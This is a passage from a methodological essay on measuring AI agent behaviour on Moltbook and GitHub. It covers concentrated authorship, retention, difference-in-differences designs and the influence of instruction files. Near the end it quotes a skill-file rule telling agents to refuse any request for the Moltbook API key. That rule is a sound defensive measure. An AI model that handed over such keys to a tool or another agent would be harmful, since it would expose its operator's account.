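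Clustering probably doesn't fully explain the change. Clustered standard errors widen the margin of error without changing the estimate, but here the estimate also fell by half, from 1.47 to 0.71 on the log-odds scale. The control variables must have caused that drop. An estimate of 1.47 with the same standard error would still have been significant. A simpler check is to remove the busiest author's 13 claims, which leaves 15 claims in 223 legal posts (6.7%) and shrinks the gap with ordinary posts from 8.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

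It also helps to report the effective number of authors, 1 / Σp², where p is each author's share of the total. This number is 10 for ten equal contributors and close to 1 when one author dominates. In Cha and Kim's data, 26 authors made all 78 strong claims, but the effective number was about 9. They compare these authors to activists who interpret events for a social movement, but acknowledge that accounts whose prompts or training favor such claims would leave the same records.

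### Five communities on Moltbook and Reddit

*Social Simulacra in the Wild*, by Goyal, Pal and colleagues, is the most thorough study of concentration. It compares five communities that exist under the same name on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people on Reddit share personal troubles. The data contain 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from 27 January to 9 February 2026.

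| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Average texts per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Most texts by one author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Authors with only one text | about 42% | about 63% |
| Share of texts by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

These figures put a lower limit of about 510 texts on the size-weighted average for Moltbook. The average would be that low only if output were equal within the top 1% of agents, excluding the busiest, and equal within the other 99%. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be at least 52, so the 73,899 texts would be equivalent to at most about 1,400 independent ones. The effective number of authors is at most 145 on Moltbook and at least 3,300 on Reddit.

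Goyal and colleagues calculated their significance tests as if every text were independent. This hardly matters for the largest differences. Agents' comments contain fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and the difference is 209 standard errors. Dividing that by seven to allow for a design effect of about 50 still leaves about 30. Words about belonging to a group differ by only 5.2 standard errors, though, so that result probably wouldn't remain significant after the same correction.

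The overlap between communities depends partly on how researchers measure it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the five communities made up a much larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit. A Reddit user who writes about philosophy, football and cooking counts as active in only one of the five. But even among the 5,042 most active Reddit authors in the data, only 2.35% wrote in more than one. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 27.9% of 46,872 Moltbook agents were active in more than one community. Price and colleagues found that 11.7% of agents that posted did so in more than one, but they didn't count comments.

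Studies that report a Gini coefficient also need to state its unit, such as posts or users. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a comment Gini of 0.889 and compares it with 0.64–0.74 in six Reddit communities. The Moltbook figure measures how unevenly comments were spread across posts, so the comparison is sound only if the Reddit figures measure the same thing rather than how unevenly comments were spread across the users who wrote them.

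Including silent accounts also raises the Gini coefficient. If a share q of accounts is active and their Gini coefficient is G, the coefficient for all accounts is 1 − q(1 − G). According to De Marzo and colleagues, only about 12% of registered Moltbook accounts ever posted or commented. At that share, a Gini of 0.84 among active accounts would become 0.98 among all accounts. Reddit has many silent members too, so a comparison should include silent accounts on both platforms or on neither.

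### Which differences survive

To check whether a few very active accounts explained their results, Goyal and colleagues repeated the language comparison in several ways. They limited each author to 10, 25 or 50 texts, gave every author equal weight, and removed the most active 1% of authors on each platform. The table shows some results for comments, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean agents used such words less than people did.

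| Type of word | All comments | At most 10 per author | Authors weighted equally | Without the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | −0.99 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.77 |
| Emotional words | −0.34 | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| "I" and similar words | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Insight ("think", "know") | +0.23 | +0.40 | +0.52 | +0.39 |
| Tentative ("maybe", "perhaps") | −0.27 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

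Goyal and colleagues conclude that the gaps are robust, and most of them are. Agents' lack of emotional language becomes clearer when busy agents are given less weight, and in posts the gap in the use of "I" grows from −1.01 to −1.19 when authors are weighted equally. Tentative language is an exception. In comments, the shortage of tentative words seems to come mainly from the busiest accounts, although Goyal and colleagues describe agents as asserting more and exploring less.

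They also measured how differently the two platforms use each community's central terms, such as "grief" or "free will", by comparing average embeddings. Offmychest had the largest distance under every condition, though it fell from 0.317 to 0.226 without the top 1%. Philosophy's distance fell from 0.221 to 0.128, moving it from second place to third, behind technology. So the finding about personal troubles remains without the top 1%, but much of the apparent difference in philosophy came from a few authors.

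Agents were easier to tell apart by their texts than people were. A classifier choosing among 50 authors identified the right one 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. With ten texts per author, the figures were 80.0% and 30.4%, so unequal amounts of text don't explain the gap. But the 50 authors came from the most active accounts, and they make up 1% of the Moltbook authors and 0.06% of the Reddit authors, so the result may not apply to ordinary agents.

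Each of these adjustments affects the comparison. A cap gives a result somewhere between the average over posts and the average over accounts. Removing the top 1% deletes nearly half of the Moltbook texts but only about a seventh of the Reddit ones.

### Why Moltbook's communities looked alike

Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify which of the five communities a text came from. It was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. The lower accuracy on Moltbook is weak evidence that AI-written text is much the same whatever the subject, because a third of the agents wrote in several communities and could have carried their habits from one to the next. When Goyal and colleagues kept only authors who wrote in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit, at 73.5%. The overlap in distinctive vocabulary between Moltbook communities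 also fell, from 0.340 to 0.194, below Reddit's 0.253.

They conclude that shared authorship explains most of the similarity, rather than anything inherent in AI-generated language. The test shows that the 60.3% can't be taken as a property of all agents, but I am more cautious about the 80.2%, for two reasons.

Restricting the sample to single-community authors introduces its own selection effect, because it keeps 99.5% of the people on Reddit but only 3,338 of the 5,042 agents. About 2,100 of the agents it keeps wrote only one text, so they could not have appeared in two communities. Among agents that wrote at least two texts, the restriction removes the roughly 58% that used more than one community. Those that stayed in one community may be specialists, perhaps because their operators set them up for a single subject. If general-purpose agents write the same way everywhere, that is a real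 property of those agents, and this test misses it by excluding them. Somebody browsing Moltbook would still find the communities as hard to distinguish as the 60.3% suggests.

The classifier may also have recognized authors instead of topics. Suppose an agent writes only about trading and ends every comment with the same slogan. If its comments appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can label the test comments correctly from the slogan alone. This shortcut works best when each author belongs to one community. Agents are also unusually easy to recognize. Copied text creates the same problem. Holtz found that seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages in the forum's first days.

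Goyal and colleagues don't report whether they kept each author's texts together when they split the data, or whether the result holds with a cap on texts per author. Putting each author entirely in either the training or the test data would remove the shortcut, and splitting the data by operator would be better still. Another useful test would be whether the same agent writes differently about philosophy and trading. This would address the original question without discarding the agents that write in several communities.

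### Who joins and who stays

Even a perfectly weighted sample covers only the agents that somebody chose to put on the forum. Their operators had heard of Moltbook, could set up an agent, and wanted it to post there. Reddit users also choose to join, but they usually write their own posts. Which agents are on Moltbook depends on the interests of their operators, who may be nothing like Reddit users.

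Most accounts were visibly active only briefly. Price and colleagues measured each account's lifespan, the time between its first and last visible action, during the first 12 days and found a median of 2.48 minutes. Nearly half (46.3%) acted only once, so their lifespan was zero. Only 13.1% lasted at least 72 hours. The average lifespan fell from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest, partly because late arrivals had less time before the data ended.

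Among Moltbook agents with at least five actions, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% had stopped acting before the last two days of a 40-day period. They contrast this with Reddit communities, which keep roughly 50–60% of new users beyond the first week. But an agent that posted every day for five weeks and then stopped would count as a dropout by the Moltbook measure and as a retained user by the Reddit one. Human retention also varies considerably. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), only around 30% of early contributors to open-source agent frameworks had returned within 30 days.

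Dropout also means something different for agents. People usually stop posting because they have lost interest or become busy, whereas an agent stops when its operator switches off the computer, removes Moltbook from the agent's checklist or stops paying for the model. Retention on Moltbook therefore mostly measures the operators' interest.

When most participants leave, an average can change even if nobody's behavior does. Suppose half of the agents have an average tone of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the other half average 0.4. The overall average is 0.3, and it rises to 0.4 if the first half leave. Between the forum's first 11 days and the week of 10–16 February, the number of posting authors fell from 32,644 to 6,926, and the average tone of comments rose from 0.276 to 0.353. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tone rose because casual and negative participants left first.

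That may be true, but the study didn't check it by following the same agents over time. The share of negative comments hardly moved, from 21.4% to 20.0%, while neutral comments fell from 18.2% to 12.1%. Comments also became much longer, from an average of 289 characters to 518. The scoring program, VADER, adds up the scores of the emotional words in a text before scaling the total, so longer comments are less likely to score as neutral. A researcher could calculate the early tone of the agents that stayed. If it was already about 0.35, the departure of other agents would explain the rise. If it was 0.28, either the agents that stayed changed or longer comments raised the scores.

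Posts can drop out too. Chen and colleagues collected data on 9 February and again a week later, and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts in between, most of them cryptocurrency spam. Spam made up 18.6% of the data with the deleted posts included and 2.1% without them. Two studies of the same days could therefore reach different conclusions about how agents behave because one collected its data a week later.

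Researchers' own filters have a similar effect. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts flooded by spam bots, which were 0.8% of posts but held about half of all stored comments. Goyal and colleagues used data from the same collection and mention no such filter, so flooding may account for some of the concentration they found. A filter can also remove the behavior a study is looking for. One sign of flooding that De Marzo and colleagues used was that the number of different authors was less than 20% of the number of comments. Two agents that exchanged 11 comments would meet this criterion (2 / 11 = 18%). Unless the filter also required duplicated text, it would remove long conversations like this one, which people say are missing from Moltbook.

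### Resampling by operator or repository

The usual way to get an honest margin of error from clustered data is to resample whole clusters, a method called the cluster bootstrap. With operators as the clusters, a researcher:

1. draws operators at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data
2. keeps all the posts of each operator drawn, counting them twice if the operator came up twice
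3. recalculates the difference between agents and humans, resampling the human authors in the same way
4. repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results

The method is unreliable when one cluster dominates. Any one operator is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so if one operator wrote half of the posts, the results will change sharply depending on whether a resample includes that operator. Reporting the difference with and without the dominant operator is then better than relying on a single interval.

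Moltbook has enough ownership data to try this. *Behind the Prompt* has owner information for every profile in its dataset. Li identified 18,651 owner accounts on X, but 30.9% of them had no followers, and one person could have created several. Agents' names can also suggest a shared operator. Li found that 31.0% of the 22,020 earliest agents belonged to groups whose names were the same apart from numbers and common endings. The 167 agents called some version of "coalition_node" probably had one operator, while the 125 called some version of "Gpt" may well have had many. A researcher could resample by owner account first, then merge owners whose agents share an unusual name, and see how much the interval widens.

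On GitHub, the natural clusters are repositories and launchers. They overlap, since one launcher can work in several repositories and one repository can have several launchers. A simple approach is to resample by each in turn and report the wider interval. Studies should report the effective number of launchers and repositories alongside the number of pull requests. For claims about coding agents in general, the number of agents matters too. Merge rates for the five coding agents in AIDev can be very precise, but five agents are a small sample for predicting how another agent will do.

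## Using changes over time: before-and-after and difference designs

Projects that use agents differ from projects that don't in unrecorded ways, which neither matching nor careful counting can correct for. Following the same project over time removes the differences that stay constant, such as subject and programming language. The researcher still has to estimate how the project would have changed without agents.

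### Before and after

The simplest design takes the whole change after adoption as the agent's effect. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits in four projects in the six months before the projects started using the agent OpenHands and the five months after. The total rose from 151 to 752, and the reported first-month increases for individual projects range from 2 to 103 times.

| Project | Months 6 to 2 before | Last month before | First month after | Months 2 to 5 after |
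|---|---|---|---|---|
| openhands-aci | 0 | 41 | 84 | 232 |
| location-map | 0 | 20 | 129 | 0 |
| revent | 49 | 0 | 103 | 1 |
| mokuro-reader | 36 | 5 | 71 | 132 |
| Total | 85 | 66 | 387 | 365 |

The figure of 103 is for revent, which had no commits in the month before adoption, so the ratio seems to come from treating zero as one. Revent had about 13 times as many commits in its first month with the agent as in an average month of the previous six, but only one in the next four months. Two other projects had no commits until the month before adoption, so they may have been about to grow anyway. In the fifth month, the four projects made 7 commits in total, compared with 66 in the last month before adoption. Khosravani and Mockus call these figures descriptive and warn that their archive lacks some recent commits, which could explain part of the decline.

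Their figures for eight projects that adopted Aider have a different problem. Commits rose in five projects and fell in three, but in six of the eight, the commits before and after add up to exactly 200. It looks as if sampling stopped at 200 commits per project. If so, each additional commit counted before adoption meant one fewer could be counted afterwards.

The same kind of comparison can also make AI look harmful. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, studied 608 projects with saved logs of developers' chats with AI coding assistants. After the first saved chat, average commits per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7. Most of these projects were young, and many young projects slow down after an initial burst of work.

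An interrupted time series allows for this by extending the earlier trend past the date of adoption. Fang and colleagues fitted:

log(1 + commits) = project effect + β₁ × months before + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + β₄ × log(1 + age)

Here β₁ is the trend before adoption, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the trend afterwards, so β₃ − β₁ measures how much the trend changed. There was no reliable jump, and the later trend was slightly negative but not significantly so, so most of the apparent collapse was probably ordinary aging. In 114 more mature projects, adoption was followed by a short burst and then a significant decline.

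This design still has no projects without AI for comparison. If a holiday or a new programming framework arrives in the same month as the AI, the estimated effect of the AI will include the effect of that other change.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences uses other projects to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

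In this invented example, the numbers are average commits per month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt an agent | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Projects that don't | 15 | 19 | +4 |
| Difference | 5 | 11 | +6 |

Comparing the adopters before and after gives an effect of 10 commits, and comparing the two groups afterwards gives 11. Difference-in-differences gives 6, which is the 10 minus the 4 commits the adopters would presumably have gained anyway, or equally the 11 minus the 5 by which they were already ahead.

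The word "presumably" stands for the parallel-trends assumption. In the notation used earlier, C(closed) is a project's outcome without agents, and the assumption is:

E[C(closed) after − C(closed) before | adopters] = E[C(closed) after − C(closed) before | others]

A difference design assumes that without agents, both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't check this directly because they never observe what the adopters' outcome would have been had they not adopted agents.

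The assumption also depends on the scale. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the adopters would have reached 25.3 commits without agents instead of 24, and the effect is an 18% increase instead of 25%. Most adoption studies analyze logarithms, so they assume equal percentage growth.

An event-study plot can partly check whether adopters and others were on similar trends before adoption. It shows the difference between the two groups in each month, relative to the difference in the month before adoption. The points before adoption should lie close to zero, and the later ones show how the effect develops. Even if the early points are close to zero, they can't rule out another change that began in the same month as the agent. In a small study, the estimates may also be too noisy to reveal a real difference in earlier trends.

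### When projects adopt at different times

Projects adopt agents in different months, and researchers used to handle this with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

outcome = project effect + month effect + β × adopted

The project effects absorb constant differences between projects, and the month effects absorb changes that affect all projects equally. But the regression also uses projects that have already adopted as controls for those that adopt later, which *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) describes as a "forbidden comparison". If the effect of adoption is still growing in the earlier projects, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimated effect in the later ones.

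Suppose two projects would each make 10 commits a month without agents. One adopts in month 2 and the other in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Late adopter | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Adoption adds 2 commits in month 2 and 8 in month 3 for the early adopter, and 2 in month 3 for the late adopter, so the average effect is 4. The regression averages two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, the early adopter gains 2 commits relative to the late one. From month 2 to month 3, the late adopter gains 2 while the early one gains 6, which the regression counts as an effect of −4. Its estimate is therefore −1, although every real effect is positive.

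The problem disappears if the effect stays constant over time, as *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains. A constant effect is unlikely for a tool that people gradually learn to use.

*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) describes two newer methods. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares the change in each group of projects that adopted in the same month with the change in projects that haven't adopted yet, then averages the results. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's imputation method estimates the project and month effects only from observations without agents, uses those effects to predict each adopter's outcome without agents, and subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome. If a third project never adopts and stays at 10 commits, both methods give the correct average of 4, while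 the ordinary regression gives 2.

In practice, the choice of method often matters less than this example suggests. Hull reran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and found that the estimate changed sign in 12.0% of comparisons with imputation and 14.9% with averaging. The sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 2.8% and 3.9% of comparisons, respectively. The newer methods also had larger standard errors, by 9% for imputation and 40% for averaging. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that the negative weights behind such reversals aren't "necessarily disqualifying", since every method here relies on assumptions that are only approximately true.

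The choice of estimation method mattered in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The estimates use 451 developers who started using AI at different times and 113 who never did. In the simplest model, adoption raised a developer's monthly pull requests by an estimated 42%. Adding month effects reduces this to 22%. Imputation gives 14% and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

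He and colleagues argue that the newer methods understate the effect because they attribute a steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. This may be right, but only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last model release in the study, too few to show much about what would have happened without it.

### Adopting an agent is not replacing a person

All of these designs estimate what happens to a project or developer that starts using agents. For projects, this is close to the admission effect defined earlier, but only among those that chose to adopt agents. It doesn't measure how an agent's work compares with a person's. A project's commits can double even if every agent pull request is worse than a human one, because the agent's work is added to what people already do.

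We also can't estimate the gap between agents and people by subtracting each one's earlier record, because the agent has no record in the project before adoption. A triple difference avoids this problem by comparing types of task instead. Suppose some projects let agents fix small bugs but not security bugs. The invented figures below are the shares of reported bugs that each group of projects fixes within 90 days.

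| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters, small bugs | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| Adopters, security bugs | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Other projects, small bugs | 58% | 61% | +3 |
| Other projects, security bugs | 50% | 51% | +1 |

The difference-in-differences is 12 − 3 = 9 points for small bugs and 5 − 1 = 4 points for security bugs. Since agents never touched the security bugs, the 4 points presumably reflect something else about the adopters, such as new funding. Subtracting those 4 points from the 9 leaves 5. This subtraction assumes that parallel trends fail by the same amount in the group of interest and the placebo group (*Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption*, 2023).

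The 5 points are the effect of opening small bugs to agents. If agents took half of those bugs, the effect averages 10 points across the bugs they took. This is the gap between an agent and a person only if a person would otherwise have worked on the same bugs. If nobody would have, it is the gap between an agent and no attempt. The estimate is also biased if agents free people to spend more time on security bugs, because the subtraction then removes part of the agents' effect.

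The design also requires data on every bug report, including those that nobody worked on, and a rule, set before anyone saw the results, about which ones agents may take. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, add that simply subtracting one difference-in-differences from another is generally invalid when the assumption holds only after adjusting for other characteristics. None of the adoption studies discussed here uses this design.

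### What changed when projects adopted coding agents

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, produced the main study of adoption in open-source projects. They built on AIDev and dated adoption to the month of a project's first agent pull request. Their sample has two groups of adopters:

- 401 agent-first projects, which showed no trace of AI code editors such as Cursor, matched with 606 controls
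- 117 projects that already used AI editors before their first agent pull request, matched with 73 controls

The study estimated the effects by imputation. The table gives average changes after adoption, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Static-analysis warnings are problems that a program flags by reading the code, and cognitive complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow.

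| | Agent-first | Already used AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added per month | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents speed up a project substantially only when they are its first AI tool, while the risks to quality appear either way. The difference in speedup is too large to be chance, but earlier use of AI editors may not be the cause. The projects that had used AI editors were also far more popular, with a median of 423 stars compared with 68, and a large project may have less room to merge code faster.

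The quality estimates are harder to interpret. Adding code usually adds warnings and complexity, even if the code is no worse line by line. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for lines of code, but adoption itself changes the amount of code, so the 35% can't be clearly read as either the total increase or the increase for a given amount of code. Some estimates also differed significantly from zero before adoption, and in the projects with AI editors, complexity was already higher two months beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues call this concerning but see no sustained trend.

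Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalyzed the same projects by whether they had committed configuration for AI tools, such as files of rules for agents. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 52.7% in those without configuration and 26.7% in those with it. Warnings rose by 24.1% without configuration and 14.0% with it, and commits rose by 37.6% and 27.5%, respectively.

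The twofold gap in complexity could be due to chance. On the log scale it is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the two estimates are independent. (They share a pool of controls, so the exact standard error would differ.) The gap may also be biased, because only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with configuration had committed any before the month of adoption. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that some teams wrote rules in response to quality problems, which would make the gap look too small. Teams may also have written them because somebody was looking after the project well, which would make it look too large.

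*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared architectural smells, such as circular dependencies between parts of a program, in 74 Java projects that adopted agentic AI tools and 77 controls. Smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7%. The event study was flat before adoption (p = 0.90), and the decline grew from 5.5% after one month to 9.5% after six.

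The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that smell density fell because the code grew, and they recommend always analyzing the numerator and denominator of such a ratio separately. The 95% confidence interval for the number of smells runs from −8% to +11%, so a moderate increase is possible. The study also lost 16 of the original 90 adopters and 13 of the 90 controls, and under the worst assumptions about those projects, the fall in density could be due to chance.

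In all three studies, adopters went on to produce more code than similar projects, at least when agents were their first AI tool. The studies provide only two independent pieces of evidence for this, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reused Agarwal and colleagues' data. The results on quality differ by measure. Code became more complex in the larger study, but architectural problems didn't clearly increase in the Java projects. Both can be true if agents write complicated code inside modules but don't change the connections between them.

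### Bursts, wrong dates and spillover

A developer might try an agent because they suddenly have a lot to do. The busy spell would then look like an effect of the agent, and the event study would show nothing unusual beforehand. In the agent-first projects, commits were 111% above the expected level in the month of adoption. That month contains a pull request by definition, whereas a control project could have been idle. If all seven months from adoption onwards count equally, the other six average about +27%, so the first-month burst doesn't account for the whole estimated effect. Reporting the effect without the month of adoption would be a simple improvement.

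The sample may also favor projects that stayed busy, because it selects adopters by what happened after adoption. Agarwal and colleagues required at least ten agent pull requests from each adopter, to exclude trivial use. This removes a project that tried an agent once and then went quiet, but control projects that went quiet remain in the sample.

The date of adoption can also be wrong. As Khosravani and Mockus showed, pull requests miss most of the projects where Claude Code leaves traces in commits. Suppose a project starts using Claude Code in March and goes from 20 to 28 commits a month, a rise of 40%, but its first agent pull request comes in July. A study that dates adoption to July would use the January to June average of 25.3 commits as its baseline and measure a rise of only 11%. Agarwal and colleagues expect dating errors to shrink their estimates, as happens in this example. But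 a first pull request might also come when a team moves from occasional use to a sprint, and the study would then attribute the sprint's extra commits to adoption.

Unnoticed agent use among the controls also shrinks the estimate. Larsen and Moghaddam found traces of AI tools in 8 of their 90 matched controls (8.9%). Dividing by 1 − 0.089, as in the dilution formula, raises the estimated fall in smell density from 6.7% to 7.4%.

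Real spillover can make an estimated effect too small or too large. Larsen and Moghaddam say it would push their estimates toward zero, which is true if controls benefit from the adopters' code. But if an agent makes one project more attractive, a volunteer might move two commits a month there from a control project. Difference-in-differences adds the gain of two to the loss of two and gives an effect of four, although the total work hasn't changed. He and colleagues had a different kind of spillover, because automated review reached nearly everybody in the company at about the same time. The month effects absorb any benefit all developers shared, so their estimate leaves it out.

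Matching can itself add bias. Agarwal and colleagues matched partly on activity in the previous six months, and their model scored a random adopter higher than a random non-adopter 92% to 99% of the time. This suggests that most projects on GitHub were poor controls, and that the matched ones were unusually active for projects without agents. For some of them, that high activity may have been temporary. If so, it would later fall back toward its normal level, and the adopters would appear to gain by comparison.

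This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. In a simulation in *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020), matching on earlier outcomes produced more bias than not matching. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) shows that matching can help when trends aren't already parallel, but creates bias when they are. Matching on six months of activity instead of one reduces this risk, because luck tends to average out. A researcher could also match on stable characteristics, such as language and age, and see whether the result holds.

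### After a popular post on Moltbook

Before-and-after designs can also use an event in an agent's own history. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared each Moltbook agent's behavior before and after its most upvoted post, with no comparison group. They report that upvotes made agents post more, especially agents with high karma, the site's running measure of approval. They also report that agents drifted away from their personas. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and the agent's persona description fell from 0.345 before the top post to 0.256 after it, and 71.0% of the agents showed a decline.

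Feng and colleagues measure posting by the share of an agent's posts that came after its top post, and they treat anything over 50% as an increase. But suppose votes have no effect and the top post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts. The expected share is then:

(n − 1) / 2n

This share is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and nearly 50% for one with a hundred. It therefore rises with the number of posts even if agents ignore votes. High-karma agents probably post more, which could explain part of the reported fall in the share from about 60% among agents with the most karma to about 35% around the middle of the ranking.

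It can't explain a share above 50%, but the forum's history might. Activity on Moltbook fell quickly, so early posts had more potential voters, and an agent's top post probably tended to come early. On 9 February alone, agents also published 356,389 of the cryptocurrency token posts described earlier, about a third of all posts in the dataset. An agent's token posts count as increased activity if they came after its top post.

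Regression to the mean doesn't explain why agents' posts become less similar to their personas after a top post. A top post probably owes some of its votes to luck, so we should expect the agent's next posts to get fewer. But the outcome here is similarity to the persona, and Feng and colleagues compare the posts before and after the top post without including the top post itself. If the similarity of an agent's posts varies around a constant level, both groups should be equally similar to the persona on average. Regression to the mean could contribute only if the "before" average included the top post and popular posts were unusually close to the persona.

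A general decline over time is a better explanation. Among agents active for at least a week, Feng and colleagues found that the running average of similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, whether or not a popular post came in between. Similarity may start higher because new agents begin by introducing themselves. Token posts could also have a large effect, because their fixed code has little to do with anyone's persona. If their similarity is 0.05 and ordinary posts stay at 0.345, the average falls from 0.345 to 0.256 when token posts rise from none to 30% of posts. Token posts made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset. The shutdown and the changes to Moltbook's instruction files also happened in the same weeks.

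These scores may not measure a persona at all. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the personas of random agents, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than both averages around the top post.

Feng and colleagues could test the effect of votes by removing the token posts and repeating the analysis around a randomly chosen post from each agent. If similarity falls as much, the votes aren't responsible. A stronger design would pair each agent with another that joined on the same day and had posted about as much, but whose post that day got few votes. Subtracting the second agent's change from the first's would remove changes common to the whole forum.

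## Separating the instructions from the model

Some of what looks like agents' own behavior on Moltbook may come from a sentence in the site's instruction files, and may change when Moltbook's managers edit that sentence. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because nearly every agent on the site works from the same sentence.

### How a file produces a pattern that looks spontaneous

A language model generates its output from the text in its context, which for an agent includes its instruction files, so wording from those files can appear in its posts. Li and colleagues found early posts on Moltbook about the "void between sessions" and about having an identity built from retrieved files, which read like existential anxiety. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenClaw's default persona file in full, including the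 lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." Those lines give an agent a topic when its checklist suggests posting. The reproduced file comes from an April release, so the wording in January may have been different. The phrase "my human", which Li traced to the platform, has a similar source. A copy of Moltbook's skill.md on ClawHub, a site for sharing such files, instructs the agent to "send your human" the link that activates its account.

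Code examples can have the same effect without recommending anything. In another copy on ClawHub, the posting example sets the community to "general" and the title to "Hello Moltbook!". Zerhoudi and colleagues found "general" in every posting example they checked, and 63.4% of all posts went to that community. Cryptocurrency transactions made up 64.1% of the posts there, so the example isn't the only cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the community's share falls to about 23% without the transactions, but they seem to have left the transactions in the total. Removing them from both the community's posts and the total gives at least 38%.

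A checklist affects which actions agents take. If it includes a step for commenting on the feed but none for rereading their own threads, agents will comment on strangers' posts and rarely return to those threads. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found step-by-step instructions in 49.2% of agent skill files and examples in 17.7%, so instructions could easily have similar effects on other platforms.

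Researchers can mistake a written rule for an emergent social norm. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found language that prompts action, such as "run" or "you should", in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Those posts were more likely than others to get replies with warning words like "unsafe" or "risky", which Manik and Wang interpret as emergent norm enforcement. But they didn't compare the replies with the agents' files, which contain many warnings. ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent*, another copy of the skill file, includes an instruction to refuse if any tool, agent or prompt asks for the Moltbook API key. An agent that applies such a rule to somebody else's post is enforcing a norm, much as a human moderator does, but the norm didn't emerge among the agents.

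Coding agents also differ in how they write. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied pull requests that fix performance problems and found that the median description was 39 words long for Codex and 393 for Copilot. In software libraries, the median was 45 words for merged fixes and 217 for rejected ones. Codex wrote 63% of the merged fixes and only 21% of the rejected ones, so the difference in length mostly reflects which agent did the work, rather than a preference among maintainers for short descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that Codex used headers and lists, while Cursor wrote polite plain text.

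Agents also receive instructions from the project they work on. Codex's system prompt, quoted in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), requires it to obey any AGENTS.md file that covers the code it changes. People write these files to explain a project's conventions, so some behavior that seems typical of Codex may come from the conventions of the projects that use it.

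### Confounder or part of the agent

Whether to adjust for instructions depends on the claim. Suppose two models run under two persona files, and these are the shares of posts about identity (the numbers are invented).

| | Default persona file | Plain persona file |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 3% |
| Model B | 8% | 2% |

If 90% of model A's operators keep the default file and only 20% of model B's do, the forum averages are 11.1% for model A and 3.2% for model B, a gap of 7.9 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 4 points when both models have the default file and to 1 point when both have the plain one.

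Instructions confound comparisons between models because they affect the outcome and are correlated with the choice of model. A researcher should compare models under the same instruction file and report which file was used, since the difference between models depends on it. The data include no model without instructions, because an agent without any would never visit the forum. "What the model does by itself" therefore has to mean what it does on average over a stated set of instructions.

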